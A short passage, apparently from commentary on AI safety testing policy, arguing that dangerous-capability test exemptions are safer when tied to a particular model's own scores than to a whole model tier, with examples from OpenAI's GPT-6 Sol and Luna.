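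Finally, weaker model tiers don't stay weak for long. If OpenAI had exempted its Sol tier from cybersecurity tests because of GPT-6 Sol's rating in September 2026, the exemption would have been out of date by November. It is safer to exempt a particular model based on its own scores, as OpenAI did when it excused GPT-6 Luna from the Critical biology tests.
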